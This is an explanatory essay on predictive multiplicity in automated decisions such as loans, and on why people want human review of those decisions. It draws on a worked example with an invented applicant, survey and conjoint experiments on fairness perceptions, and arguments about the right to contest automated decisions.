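# Human Review of Automated Decisions: Why People Want It and Whether It Can Scale

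## How automated decisions become ambiguous, and where people can step in

A decision is automated when it follows from a computer model's output without a person deciding it. Banks make such decisions about loans, employers about job applicants, and tax offices about whom to audit. In human review, a person examines the case and can change the outcome, either before the decision is made or afterwards, on appeal. Review takes time and money, so the case for it rests partly on how often a model's answer is open to real doubt. One source of doubt is that equally good models can give the same person opposite answers, which ordinary accuracy figures don't show.

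Consumer lending shows how this happens. Dina, an invented applicant, asks a bank for a loan. She has a steady job but moved to the country two years ago, so her credit history is short. According to *Retail Lending*, a booklet from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, most banks get an applicant's credit history from a credit bureau and her income, housing and employment from the application form. Most retail lenders also use a credit score, which predicts future payment from the records of past borrowers. Dina's bank feeds all of this into a model that returns one number, her estimated chance of repaying, which is 38%. The bank lends only at 50% or above (a real bank would want much better odds, but 50% keeps the arithmetic simple), so it sends her a refusal without anyone opening her file.

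The model produced only the 38% figure. The bank chose the cut-off, and could turn some refusals into approvals by moving it, without changing the model.

### Two good models, different answers

Suppose the bank's analysts now train a second model on the same records and run both models on eight applicants. The last column shows whether each applicant would repay the loan, which no real bank knows about the people it turns away.

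| Applicant | Model 1 | Model 2 | Would repay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 91%, approve | 88%, approve | Yes |
| Beth | 77%, approve | 81%, approve | Yes |
| Carl | 62%, approve | 43%, refuse | No |
| Dina | 38%, refuse | 64%, approve | Yes |
| Ewa | 49%, refuse | 51%, approve | No |
| Finn | 35%, refuse | 58%, approve | No |
| Gita | 49%, refuse | 48%, refuse | Yes |
| Hal | 12%, refuse | 9%, refuse | No |

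Both models are right about five of the eight people, so the bank can't choose between them on accuracy. Under Model 1, the bank refuses five people. If it switched to Model 2, it would approve three of them (Dina, Ewa and Finn) and refuse Carl, who gets a loan under Model 1.

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several models are about equally accurate but give different answers for the same person. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines this precisely by comparing the most accurate model available, h₀, with its competitors, which are all models of the same type whose error rate is at most that of h₀ plus a small tolerance, ε. Multiplicity exists if any competitor gives anyone a different answer from h₀. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose answer at least one competitor would reverse. *Discrepancy* is the largest share whose answers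 would change if h₀ were replaced by a single competitor.

Those two figures can differ widely. In a toy example from the same paper, 100 people each have two yes-or-no features, with 25 people for every combination, and the outcome is positive only for those who have exactly one of the two. A linear model, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off, can classify at most 75 of them correctly. Four different linear models reach that limit, each wrong about a different 25 people. Switching from any one of these models to another changes the answer for 50 people, but across all four, the answer for each of the 100 depends on which model someone picked.

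When two yes-or-no models disagree about a person, one of them must be wrong, so the number of disagreements cannot exceed the two models' errors added together. In the bank's table, that limit is six. The models actually disagree about four people, because both are wrong about Gita, and a shared error produces no disagreement. Marx and colleagues prove more generally that discrepancy is at most twice the error rate of h₀, plus ε, so more accurate models have less room to disagree.

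Equally good models exist because building one involves many choices that the data do not settle. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, lists how developers filter the data, which features they include, what type of model they fit, and the random seed, the number that sets the randomness in training. Developers make some of these choices for good reasons and others out of habit, but they have no reason to prefer one seed over another. The statistician Leo Breiman retrained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. Hsu and du Pin Calmon (2022) repeated the experiment with newer networks in *Rashomon Capacity*.

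Credit scorers have long known about the problem. *Comment*, a 2006 article on classifier technology in credit scoring, describes practitioners who keep to regions where small changes in modelling choices barely affect the results. This is sensible, but it protects Dina only if the bank's analysts try other modelling choices.

### Close calls, disagreements and thin files

An ambiguous prediction is one that the system cannot settle, because equally good models disagree on it or because its probability lies near the cut-off. Often both are true, but the table shows each condition separately. Gita's scores are 49% and 48%, so the models agree almost exactly, and she narrowly misses a loan under both. Dina's scores are 38% and 64%, so the models conflict even though neither score is especially close to 50%.

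A count of reversed decisions can easily mislead. Ewa's two scores, 49% and 51%, are practically the same, yet the cut-off turns them into a refusal and an approval. Hsu and du Pin Calmon use this same pair of numbers to argue that such counts overstate multiplicity, and they propose measuring the spread of the scores instead. Counts can also miss large differences. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two models that return identical yes-or-no answers for everybody but put one person's risk at 9.3% and 40.0%. A 50% cut-off would hide this difference, but a lender that moved the cut-off to 30%, or set interest rates by risk, would treat that person very differently depending on the model.

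One condition can hold without the other because uncertainty has two sources. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) uses the coin flip as its standard example of irreducible uncertainty, since all good models of a fair coin agree on 50%. If Gita's repayment depends on whether her employer closes next spring, and nothing in the records helps predict that, a hundred more models will also give figures near 49%. Ganesh and colleagues accordingly conclude that comparing models adds little when uncertainty is of this kind. Dina's case looks more like a lack of knowledge. Perhaps Model 1 puts great weight on her short credit history and Model 2 on her steady income, and the bank's past records fit both patterns equally well. More data on borrowers like her could show which pattern is more accurate.

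Models can agree and still be wrong, as Gita's case shows. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes multiplicity as a question of whether an equally valid model could have made a different prediction, which is separate from whether the prediction is correct.

In one real system, close calls and disagreements between models mostly coincided. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether an inmate will return to prison after release. From the records of more than 17,500 releases, they built 78 alternative models of similar accuracy. The models weighted the inmates' characteristics very differently, but their errors largely overlapped. They gave conflicting answers for about 30% of the people in the test data,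 and these conflicts were concentrated near the cut-off, so a simple check for close scores would have caught much of the disagreement. Singh and Castillo had also required that rehabilitation never raise a person's score and that error rates stay similar across groups, and they suggest that these requirements may have reduced the disagreement. A bank that imposes no such requirements may not see the same result.

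Missing or unusual information is a separate cause of doubt, and harder to detect. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked credit records for 50 million US consumers to mortgage data and found that a widely used credit score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. Training separate models for each group hardly narrowed the gap, and neither did giving disadvantaged groups more weight in training. About half of the gap came from the credit files themselves, which showed few loans, short histories, past defaults and little variety of accounts, and a better model cannot supply information that is missing from a file like Dina's.

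A thin file may cause models to disagree, as it does for Dina, or to all agree on the wrong answer. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) warns that biases in the available features and training data can lead every good model to rate some qualified people as risky. A bank that looks only for disagreement will miss them. The remedy also varies by applicant. A loan officer can ask Dina for payslips or a credit record from abroad, but there may be nothing useful to ask Gita for if no one can predict what will happen to her employer.

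### Where a person can enter

People can step in earliest at the decision itself, using the model as an aid. In Catalan prisons, social workers, psychologists and lawyers on the staff consider the RisCanvi risk level in their evaluations, which then inform judges' rulings on parole. But the model's output can effectively become the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit information company. *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), from the CJEU, explains that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank gives it a determining role in granting credit. EU data protection law prohibits such decisions in principle, even when a loan officer signs whatever the score implies.

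A person can instead check the model's decision before it takes effect. Dina's refusal would then wait in a queue until a staff member confirmed or overturned it. The model's answer comes first and stands unless somebody objects.

Under deferral, the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it, and the deferral rate is the share of all cases that it passes on. US banks already use a version of this. The OCC's *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026), a handbook for bank examiners, describes automated systems that sort applications into four groups: automatic approval, automatic decline, recommended approval and recommended decline. The two recommended groups generally go to a staff member, but most unsecured loans never reach a staff member. Deferral also requires someone to take the case. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer,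 Kim and colleagues, 2025), a survey of US adults on what should happen when two models disagree, points out that a system that merely abstains on a loan application has in effect denied it.

On appeal, a person reviews only the cases that decision subjects contest. This is cheap for the bank, since many people never complain, but it puts the work on applicants such as Dina, who must first suspect that something went wrong. Finally, auditors can examine a sample of finished cases. An audit may come too late for anyone in the sample, but it can expose a fault that affects thousands of later applicants. The OCC expects such reviews periodically, by internal audit or another independent function, even for loans that a bank's staff decide by hand.

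Which of these would satisfy Dina depends on what she objects to. Meyer and colleagues, drawing on the organisational psychologists Colquitt and Rodell, distinguish several kinds of fairness. Distributive fairness concerns only whether the outcomes are fair, and procedural fairness only whether the bank reached its decision in a fair way. Informational fairness requires that the details of how the bank decided be available.

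Dina has a procedural complaint even if the bank's lending is fair overall, because her refusal depended on which of two equally accurate models the bank happened to install. US credit law requires lenders to justify refusals, and Meyer and colleagues note that this is harder when an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) adds that such conflicts make decisions harder to contest. Sometimes an applicant cannot even make that argument. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how a phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check, even though her credit score was good. She had to go to the data protection authority, and the dispute reached the CJEU.

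### What deferral costs

If the bank deferred every applicant on whom its two models disagree, four of the eight would go to a loan officer, a deferral rate of 50%. If it also deferred anyone within two points of the cut-off, Gita would join them and the rate would rise to 62.5%. The table deliberately includes many hard cases, but at any scale, each deferred case gets a person's attention and reduces the saving that justified using the model.

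Suppose the bank handles 10,000 applications a year, a staff review costs $40, and the model costs $160,000 a year to build, maintain and run. Having staff review every application would cost $400,000, so full automation saves $240,000. If the model defers 10% of applications to staff, the bank saves $200,000. At 50% it saves $40,000, and at 60% it saves nothing. Deferred applicants also wait longer for an answer. According to the OCC, many bank managers prefer to send as many applications as possible through the automated routes "for cost and efficiency reasons".

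There are four main views on who should decide a case like Dina's. The first is that a person should, because anyone whose life a decision affects is owed the judgement of a human being who can listen and answer for the result. The second is that the model should, because human reviewers are slow, costly and inconsistent and may make the outcome worse. The third is a compromise in which the model decides clear cases and people decide ambiguous ones. The fourth is that neither can be trusted with discretion, so cases should be settled by published rules, fixed defaults or lotteries that anyone can check.

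## What experiments show about the preference for human review

When asked how to settle a case on which two good models disagree, most people want a person to decide it. The strength of this preference depends heavily on the question. People choose a human expert over a coin flip by a wide margin, but they favour humans much less once they know that an algorithm performs equally well. Even a reviewer who barely looks at the case can make a decision seem fair.

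### Settling a disagreement between two models

The most direct evidence comes from Meyer and colleagues, who analysed 358 responses to their survey of US adults. The survey began with a short lesson on how two AI models can be equally good but make different mistakes. Each participant then read about one of eight uses of AI. Four had high stakes: detecting tumours, offering preventive care, putting employees on probation and selecting people for tax audits. Four had low stakes: upgrading airline passengers, rebooking passengers from a full flight, giving customers early access to a discount app and removing fake reviews. The survey did not cover loan decisions, which people in a preliminary survey rated about as high-stakes as tax audits.

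Before seeing any options, the 358 participants said what the organisation should do if its two models disagreed, and 244 suggested involving a person. More than 80% did so for the two medical tasks and for job probation, but only about half for tax audits and seat upgrades. Seventeen people proposed a specific rule, ten suggested choosing at random, and six wanted to ask the person affected.

Participants then made eight choices, each between two methods of settling the disagreement. The survey drew these pairs at random from a list of six methods, or five where one was impossible (for example, an airline cannot upgrade everybody). A method that people neither liked nor disliked would be chosen in half its comparisons.

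| What happens when the models disagree | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| A human expert decides | 79.5% |
| Developers train a more complex model and use its answer | about 60% |
| The person gets the better outcome | about 58% |
| The original model's answer stands | about 42% |
| The person gets the worse outcome | about 33% |
| Chance decides | 27.9% |

Meyer and colleagues report the highest and lowest figures, and the others are calculated from the differences they report. Dina's bank, like most organisations, installed one model and let its answer stand. Participants generally disliked this but disliked random choice even more. This is odd, because an applicant who meets the system only once has no more control over the bank's choice of model than over a coin flip. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people may value a fixed model for being predictable and accountable. The result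 also conflicts with a philosophical argument that lotteries are the fairest response to arbitrary decisions.

Two features of the survey probably led more participants to choose the human expert. Participants read that each model worked well because it usually agreed with human experts, which made the experts the standard of correctness. They were also given no error rate for the experts, so they had little reason to expect that an expert might get the case wrong. The question concerned only cases on which the models disagreed. Someone who wants an expert for those cases may be happy for a model to decide the rest, so the 79.5% is better evidence of support for deferral than of support for having people decide everything.

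### Stakes, cost and a puzzle about fairness

People chose the human expert in about 10 percentage points more comparisons in high-stakes tasks than in low-stakes ones, while they chose options that gave the person the worse outcome in about 17 points fewer.

Meyer and colleagues also attached a drawback to some of the survey's options, meant to annoy people without deterring them, such as $5 on an airline ticket, a $5 fee for filing taxes or an extra 15 minutes in a doctor's waiting room. In comparisons across all eight tasks, people chose options without a drawback 22.5 percentage points more often than options with one. But in three high-stakes tasks (tumour detection, preventive care and job probation), the drawback made no statistically significant difference.

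This doesn't show that people would pay whatever human review costs. Only about 45 participants saw each task, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect, and in all three tasks participants chose the options with a cost slightly less than half the time. The costs were also small. For example, nobody had to accept a higher interest rate to get a human reviewer.

Learning about multiplicity did not make people think a system less fair overall. Participants answered the same four questions on a scale from −3 to 3, first after reading about the AI system and again after learning that a second, equally good model often disagreed with it. The average rating barely changed. Their confidence that the system would make good and fair decisions fell by 0.12 points, but their belief that using AI was appropriate rose by 0.13. Philosophers and computer scientists had mostly expected the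 opposite, because their main objection to multiplicity is procedural.

Meyer and colleagues consider three explanations. The experts may have exaggerated the problem, participants may not have understood it, or the survey may have failed to pick up participants' real views. The survey's design gives some support to the third. Participants took the lesson on multiplicity before they gave their first ratings, so the comparison measures only the effect of learning that multiplicity occurs in this particular task. Participants also never learned that a different model would have reversed a decision about them, as Dina would if the bank showed her both scores. Meyer and colleagues expect that learning this would lower fairness ratings.

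### Why people might want a person

Psychologists were studying what makes a procedure seem fair long before banks used machine learning. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, draw two competing accounts from this research.

According to the error-correction account, people value a procedure because it gives them some control over the outcome. Dina would want an appeal because a loan officer might see why her credit history is short and approve the loan. This account goes back to a 1975 book by the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker.

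Allan Lind and Tom Tyler developed the other account in the 1980s. They argued that people also read a procedure as a sign of their standing. An authority that listens to someone shows respect for that person, even if the decision stays the same. In one of the best-known supporting studies, published by Lind, Kanfer and Earley in 1990, people judged a decision fairer when they had a chance to speak, even if it came too late to change anything.

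Some people also object that an algorithm reduces them to numbers. Binns and colleagues titled a 2018 paper on such reactions *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage*. Newman, Fast and Harmon found in 2020 that people do not always see a hiring procedure as fair when it removes bias between groups but overlooks individual circumstances. This objection fits either account. A bank that ignores Dina's circumstances may misjudge whether she will repay, but she might also resent being treated as a 38% even if the figure were accurate.

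Demand for human review should fall as models improve if people want it only to correct mistakes. But if they want it as a sign of respect, even a nearly perfect model would leave many of them dissatisfied.

### A test with job seekers

To separate the two accounts, an experiment has to vary the procedure and the error rate independently. Wang and colleagues did this in a conjoint experiment with 1,919 job seekers in the United States. Each job seeker compared eight pairs of hiring systems and chose which system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, whether applicants could ask for a human evaluation from the start or appeal to a person after a rejection, whether they received an explanation, whether an independent auditor checked for bias, and whether the system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. This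 let the researchers estimate how much each feature changed people's choices on average.

| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that a job seeker chose it |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a person decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| AI screens first and a person decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 points |
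| Applicants can appeal to a person after rejection | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| Applicants receive a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 points |

Participants therefore valued having a person involved in the decision about as much as preventing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. They valued features that an applicant can use personally, such as an appeal, more than an audit of the whole system.

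The appeal offers the clearest test of the error-correction account, and job seekers valued it about equally at every error rate. An applicant who cares only about correcting mistakes should want an appeal much more when the system makes more of them. For example, if appeals rescue half of all wrongly rejected applicants, then out of 100 qualified people, an appeal would save five when the system wrongly rejects 10% and 15 when it wrongly rejects 30%. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any change of less than five points as negligible. The changes for the appeal and for the option of a human evaluation from the start stayed within a stricter limit of three points, and the change for the bias audit stayed within five.

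The effect of human involvement did not fit the error-correction account either, because it showed no sign of increasing with the error rate. Human involvement raised the chance that people chose a system by 28.5 percentage points when the error rate was 10%, 28.9 points at 20% and 23.9 points at 30%. The drop at 30% is hard to interpret because it was not significant under a different statistical model.

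In the version where AI screens first, the human recruiter sees only the applicants the AI has passed, and so cannot reverse a wrongful rejection. Job seekers still valued this arrangement almost as much as having a person decide on every application, and their slight preference for the latter did not grow with the error rate. Some respondents may not have noticed the difference. But if they did, they were not choosing the recruiter mainly to correct the AI's wrongful rejections.

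These results do not prove that job seekers want appeals because they want respect. Wang and colleagues did not measure people's reasons, and they note that a wish for dignity or a distrust of unaccountable systems would produce the same pattern. Applicants may also doubt that appeals work well at a company whose system makes many mistakes, which would cancel out the greater need for them. Or they may take the existence of an appeal as evidence that the system performs better than its stated error rate. The lowest error rate tested was 10%, so the experiment cannot show whether people would still want an appeal against a system that hardly ever made mistakes.

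The appeals were also free, and respondents were not told how long they took or how often they succeeded. This matters for the comparison with error rates, because respondents could imagine an ideal appeal but had to take the percentage of wrongful rejections as given.

Beliefs about accuracy do seem to explain part of the preference in other settings. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) asked 1,598 people to judge procedures for predicting where crime will occur, admitting pupils to schools and matching refugees with towns. People gave the highest fairness ratings to procedures in which officials used an algorithm's prediction while staying closely involved, partly because they expected this to be more accurate. They gave the lowest ratings to fully automated decisions, but beliefs about accuracy did not explain those low ratings.

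### How much review is enough to seem fair

If people value human involvement for its own sake, very little of it might satisfy them. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested this in two experiments with 7,651 participants. Participants rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration procedures in which a judge decided alone, an algorithm decided alone, or a judge considered the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. According to a seminar summary with the same title (Hermstrüwer, 2026), some participants read about a judge who reviewed the case thoroughly and others about one who reviewed it briefly.

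Participants rated an algorithm acting alone as less fair than a human judge, a difference the researchers call the human–AI fairness gap. The gap closed when a judge reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even with minimal scrutiny.

Chen and colleagues warn that this could encourage what they call human-washing, in which token human oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Dina's bank, for instance, could pay someone to spend five seconds confirming each refusal. Customers might then think the process fairer, although the bank would still refuse the same people. The law on meaningful human involvement sets a higher standard, because it requires that the reviewer could really have changed the outcome. But a bank that judged its reviewers by customer surveys alone would have little reason to give them more time.

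The earlier experiment by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach partly supports this worry. When officials usually just followed the algorithm, people rated the procedure as no less fair than one in which officials decided without any algorithm. Unlike in the courtroom experiments, closer involvement by officials raised the ratings further, so people could evidently tell a thorough reviewer from a superficial one, at least in decisions about policing, schools and refugees.

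Token review did not reassure everyone equally. Chen and colleagues found that adding a human judge closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. One possible reason is that a judge's involvement most reassures people who already trust judges. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe a study by Miller and Keiser (2021) that fits this explanation. Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer when they saw a picture suggesting that Black people were underrepresented in the local police department. An average fairness rating can hide such differences, including the views of people who may have the most reason to worry about biased decisions.

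A human reviewer isn't the only way to make automated decisions seem fairer. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people in Germany to judge decisions about refugees, daycare places and university admissions. In one case, an asylum seeker in Cologne had asked to move to a reception centre in Hamburg to be near his sister. Some participants saw only the decision. Others also saw a reason, which was either an empty statement that the authorities had followed the applicable regulations, a list of general criteria, or an explanation of how those criteria applied to the particular person. The individual explanations stated either what had caused the decision or what would have had to be different for it to change.

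Individual explanations made both human and automated decisions seem fairer, but they helped automated decisions more, and in some cases effectively closed the gap in perceived fairness. This suggests that people want a human reviewer partly as evidence that someone, or something, has considered their own case. It would cost a bank far less to write to Dina that her short credit history led to the refusal than to have a loan officer reconsider her application.

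An explanation does not correct a mistake, however. It could cause a problem similar to human-washing if customers trust a bank more because it gives well-written reasons for bad decisions. Participants had no way to check whether the reasons were true, since the researchers had written them for the experiment. In the study of job seekers, an explanation was worth less than half as much as involving a person in the decision.

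### When people accept or prefer an algorithm

Algorithm aversion is researchers' term for the tendency to favour human decisions over algorithmic ones that are equally good or better. In a 2015 paper, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if they would forgive a person for the same mistakes. They later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the permitted adjustments were too small to improve the forecasts noticeably.

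Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people in some settings show the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, and rely more on an algorithm's advice than on a person's. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach review earlier research in which students thought an algorithm would make fairer and less biased admissions decisions than a university committee. They also describe a study in which public employees considered human decisions fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, but automated ones fairer for simple tasks.

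The largest experiment to vary the decision-makers' performance found only a modest preference for humans. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, asked about 9,000 people in the United States to choose between decision-makers for pretrial release or bank loans. Each description gave the share of released defendants who committed crimes, or of borrowers who defaulted. It also gave the shares of White and minority people wrongly jailed or refused a loan.

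Some respondents chose between a human and an algorithm whose performance figures came from the same ranges. They picked the human about 54% of the time for pretrial release and 52% for loans, leads of 7.6 and 4.3 percentage points. For pretrial release, they would have chosen the algorithm as often as an otherwise identical human if its crime rate had been eight points lower. For loans, the average effects that Bansak and Paulson report imply that a default rate about one point lower would have been enough.

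These averages combine groups with opposing preferences. In the pretrial scenario, about a third of respondents believed that real-world algorithms are both fairer than humans and better at keeping crime low. They chose the algorithm 56% of the time. About 40% believed that humans are better on both counts, and they chose the human 63% of the time. This suggests that many people prefer humans because they expect them to perform better, and do not fully trust the figures they are shown. Respondents even rated the human decision-makers' performance as better overall, although the experiment had made it equal. But disliking algorithms could also lead people to believe that they perform badly.

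Cost and accuracy also mattered more than human involvement in a British experiment on public services. In December 2019, Horvath, James and colleagues asked 2,143 people to choose between systems for issuing work visas and parking permits (*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, 2023). An administrator handled every application, but the algorithm made between 25% and 100% of the decision. The algorithm's accuracy ranged from 80% to 99%, and the cost of a visa application ranged from £10 to £1,000.

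For both visas and residential parking permits, respondents preferred the systems with the most human involvement. This effect was small compared with the effects of cost and accuracy. Respondents disliked inaccurate systems about as much whether or not an administrator made most of the decision, which is hard to explain if they saw the administrator mainly as a safeguard against the algorithm's mistakes.

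A third group of applications involved parking permits based on need and caring responsibilities, where officials had wide discretion. Respondents preferred to limit the human share of the decision to 25%, which may seem surprising because individual circumstances matter so much in these cases. Perhaps respondents feared that officials would use their discretion inconsistently or favour certain applicants.

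People's opinion of an algorithm can depend on what they compare it with. Florian Stoeckel and colleagues surveyed 11,000 people in eight European countries, according to a University of Exeter news release. They asked respondents how likely they thought they were to face discrimination from AI and from human recruiters in public-sector hiring. The half who considered human recruiters first viewed AI more favourably than the other half. People may therefore show a stronger preference for humans in a survey that offers "a human expert" without mentioning how often experts are biased or mistaken.

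The evidence on loans is mixed. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Yurrita and colleagues in which adding a human supervisor to an automated loan system did not make it seem fairer, although participants valued explanations and the ability to contest a decision. They also cite a 2022 study by Lyons and colleagues, which found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. Dina might therefore prefer a quick and serious reconsideration of her application to a guarantee that a loan officer had supervised the model.

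### Why the results differ

The experiments asked about different kinds of human involvement. Meyer and colleagues told participants that two models had disagreed about a case and asked who should settle it. Bansak and Paulson asked who should make all the decisions, and described humans and algorithms as having equally good records. Unsurprisingly, people wanted a human much more in the first situation. Yurrita and colleagues described a person who supervised the system, while Wang and colleagues specified who made the final decision. This difference may explain why only Wang and colleagues found a large effect.

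Two studies provide weak evidence that people may also answer differently when they imagine the decision happening to them. Job seekers chose a system that would evaluate them, and human involvement raised its chance of being chosen by about 27 points. Bansak and Paulson's respondents judged decision-makers who would deal with other people, and they favoured the human by less than eight points. The evidence is weak because the studies covered different decisions, and because the job seekers were comparing AI alone with AI plus a person, a combination that most of the evidence suggests people like. To isolate the effect of being the subject, a researcher would have to present the same decision to both groups.

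The results also depend on how people are asked to answer. A forced choice makes respondents pick one option even if they think both are acceptable, or neither, so it can reveal a consistent preference that has little effect on whether they consider a system fair. In Horvath and colleagues' experiment, respondents often chose the option with more human involvement, but that involvement hardly changed their fairness ratings. Ratings rose slightly for visas when a person made most of the decision, and there was no detectable effect for parking permits. Other studies found closer agreement between choices and ratings. When Wang and colleagues asked job seekers to rate how acceptable each system was, the features ranked in nearly the same order as in the forced choices.

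Almost all of these studies used hypothetical decisions, and people may behave differently when something is at stake. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 Pew Research Center poll in which about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions. Yet in their own survey, job seekers were on average more inclined to apply to such employers than to regard AI hiring as legitimate. Someone who needs a job may apply anyway, so a steady flow of applications does not show that people accept a company's hiring methods.

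Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan's *Ruled by Robots* (2024) is an exception because real money was at stake. Participants in this online experiment could choose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute earnings among them. More than 60% chose the algorithm, but when participants later judged the resulting decisions, they viewed those made by people more favourably. Dividing a sum of money is much simpler than deciding who should get a loan or go to prison, so the result may not apply to those decisions.

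## The case that a person should decide

Most people want a human reviewer, but that alone does not oblige a bank to provide one. The argument for an obligation is that the bank must be able to justify its decision to Dina if it refuses her a loan. It cannot do so by pointing to the model it happened to choose if an equally good model would have approved her. A person could hear facts missing from her file, make an exception and answer for the result.

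### Why accuracy is not enough

Companies usually defend a model by its accuracy. In *Model Multiplicity* (2022), Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas explain why this defence fails in a case like Dina's. The bank can truthfully tell Dina that no available model is more accurate than its own, but she can reply that an equally accurate model would have given her the loan. Black and colleagues call this a crisis in justifiability.

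Dina can fairly demand a better reason than accuracy, but her reply does not entitle her to the loan. If the bank approved everyone whom either model approves, it would lend to six of the eight applicants in the earlier table, and three would default. Under Model 1 alone, it lends to three, and one defaults. If the bank trained enough models, a large share of the people it refuses might find one that approves them, and it could not lend to them all.

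That reason need not come from a loan officer. Black and colleagues want developers to choose between equally accurate models on other grounds, such as fairness between groups or how easily people can understand the model. If the bank picked Model 1 because its errors are spread more evenly across groups, it can tell Dina so. She may find this unsatisfying because the reason applies to everyone the model assesses and isn't specific to her. But a loan officer's decision can be arbitrary too, since Dina's approval may depend on which of two equally competent officers handles her file.

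### The right to be an exception

Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan start from a different problem in *The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022). Even a very accurate rule is wrong for some people, usually through no fault of their own. Cen and Raghavan argue that a decision-maker should therefore not presume that the rule suits a particular person, and may apply it only after taking reasonable care to check that the person is not an exception. The more harm a mistake could do, the more care the decision-maker owes, from almost none for an online shop choosing an advertisement to a great deal for a parole board.

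Cen and Raghavan propose three considerations: how far the rule reflects the individual's own circumstances, how uncertain its answer remains, and how much harm an error would cause. Dina has a strong claim on the first two because the model has no data on her credit history abroad and a second model gives a conflicting answer. Her claim on the third depends on what she needs the loan for.

This argument also applies to people the argument from multiplicity leaves out. Gita's two scores are 49% and 48%, so she cannot point to a rival model that would have approved her. She can still argue that a prediction this uncertain is a weak basis for refusing her, even if a closer look might not settle the question.

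The right to be an exception does not guarantee anyone a favourable answer, and none of the three considerations mentions a human being. A bank could satisfy part of it by adding foreign credit records to its model. Facts that no developer anticipated are harder to handle. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives some examples. A misplaced comma can make a payment look like fraud, a person's address field may be empty because the authorities protect the address, and a warehouse worker may clock in late because of a dentist's appointment. A reviewer who knows what to look for will spot such things quickly.

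### What a useful appeal involves

In *The Right to Contest AI* (*Columbia Law Review*, 2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that people should have an individual right to contest automated decisions, in addition to audits and design standards. Those measures dominate American proposals for regulating AI, but they do little for someone whom a system has already refused. Kaminski and Urban build on due process, the legal tradition under which an authority that takes something from a person must give notice and a fair chance to answer.

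They look for models in dispute procedures that already handle many cases, including the American rules for credit card bills. A cardholder who spots a wrong charge has 60 days to write to the card company. The company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and the cardholder can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. These rules make the right to dispute a charge useful to ordinary people because they set deadlines and determine who bears the cost of waiting. A bank that promised Dina "human review" with no deadline and no duty to give reasons would offer her less than cardholders already get.

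### How much of this requires a human being

A bank can give Dina a specific and honest reason without having a person decide her case. The need to consider new facts used to be a stronger argument for involving people, because software could do little with a letter that didn't fit a standard form. Language models can now read such a letter and the payslips and bank statements attached to it.

Making an exception to the bank's rule takes authority as well as understanding. The bank could give software that authority, but it would then have to justify the software's exceptions to the applicants who did not get one. It would have to justify a loan officer's exceptions too. The officer can at least explain them to a manager or a court, though people do not always know their own reasons.

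Accountability requires people, because nobody can dismiss, question or fine a model, but the accountable person need not decide each case. A bank's directors can answer for a lending system without reading any files, and they have more power to fix it than a junior reviewer does. Adding a human reviewer can even shift blame away from the people who chose the model. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also warns organisations not to leave responsibility with the reviewer alone.

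Some people also hold that anyone facing a serious loss deserves the attention of a person who can understand what the loss means, even if the decision stays the same. An explanation or a complaints form cannot provide that attention. The job seekers who valued an appeal equally at every error rate may have felt this way. But the claim does not follow from facts about model accuracy or multiplicity, so a reader who rejects it can accept the rest of the argument and still let the model decide. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, whose view the next section covers, argues against a right to a human decision.

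The argument therefore most strongly supports giving people specific reasons for a decision and an appeal to someone who can change the outcome. It gives much weaker support to having a person decide every case from the start.

### European and British law

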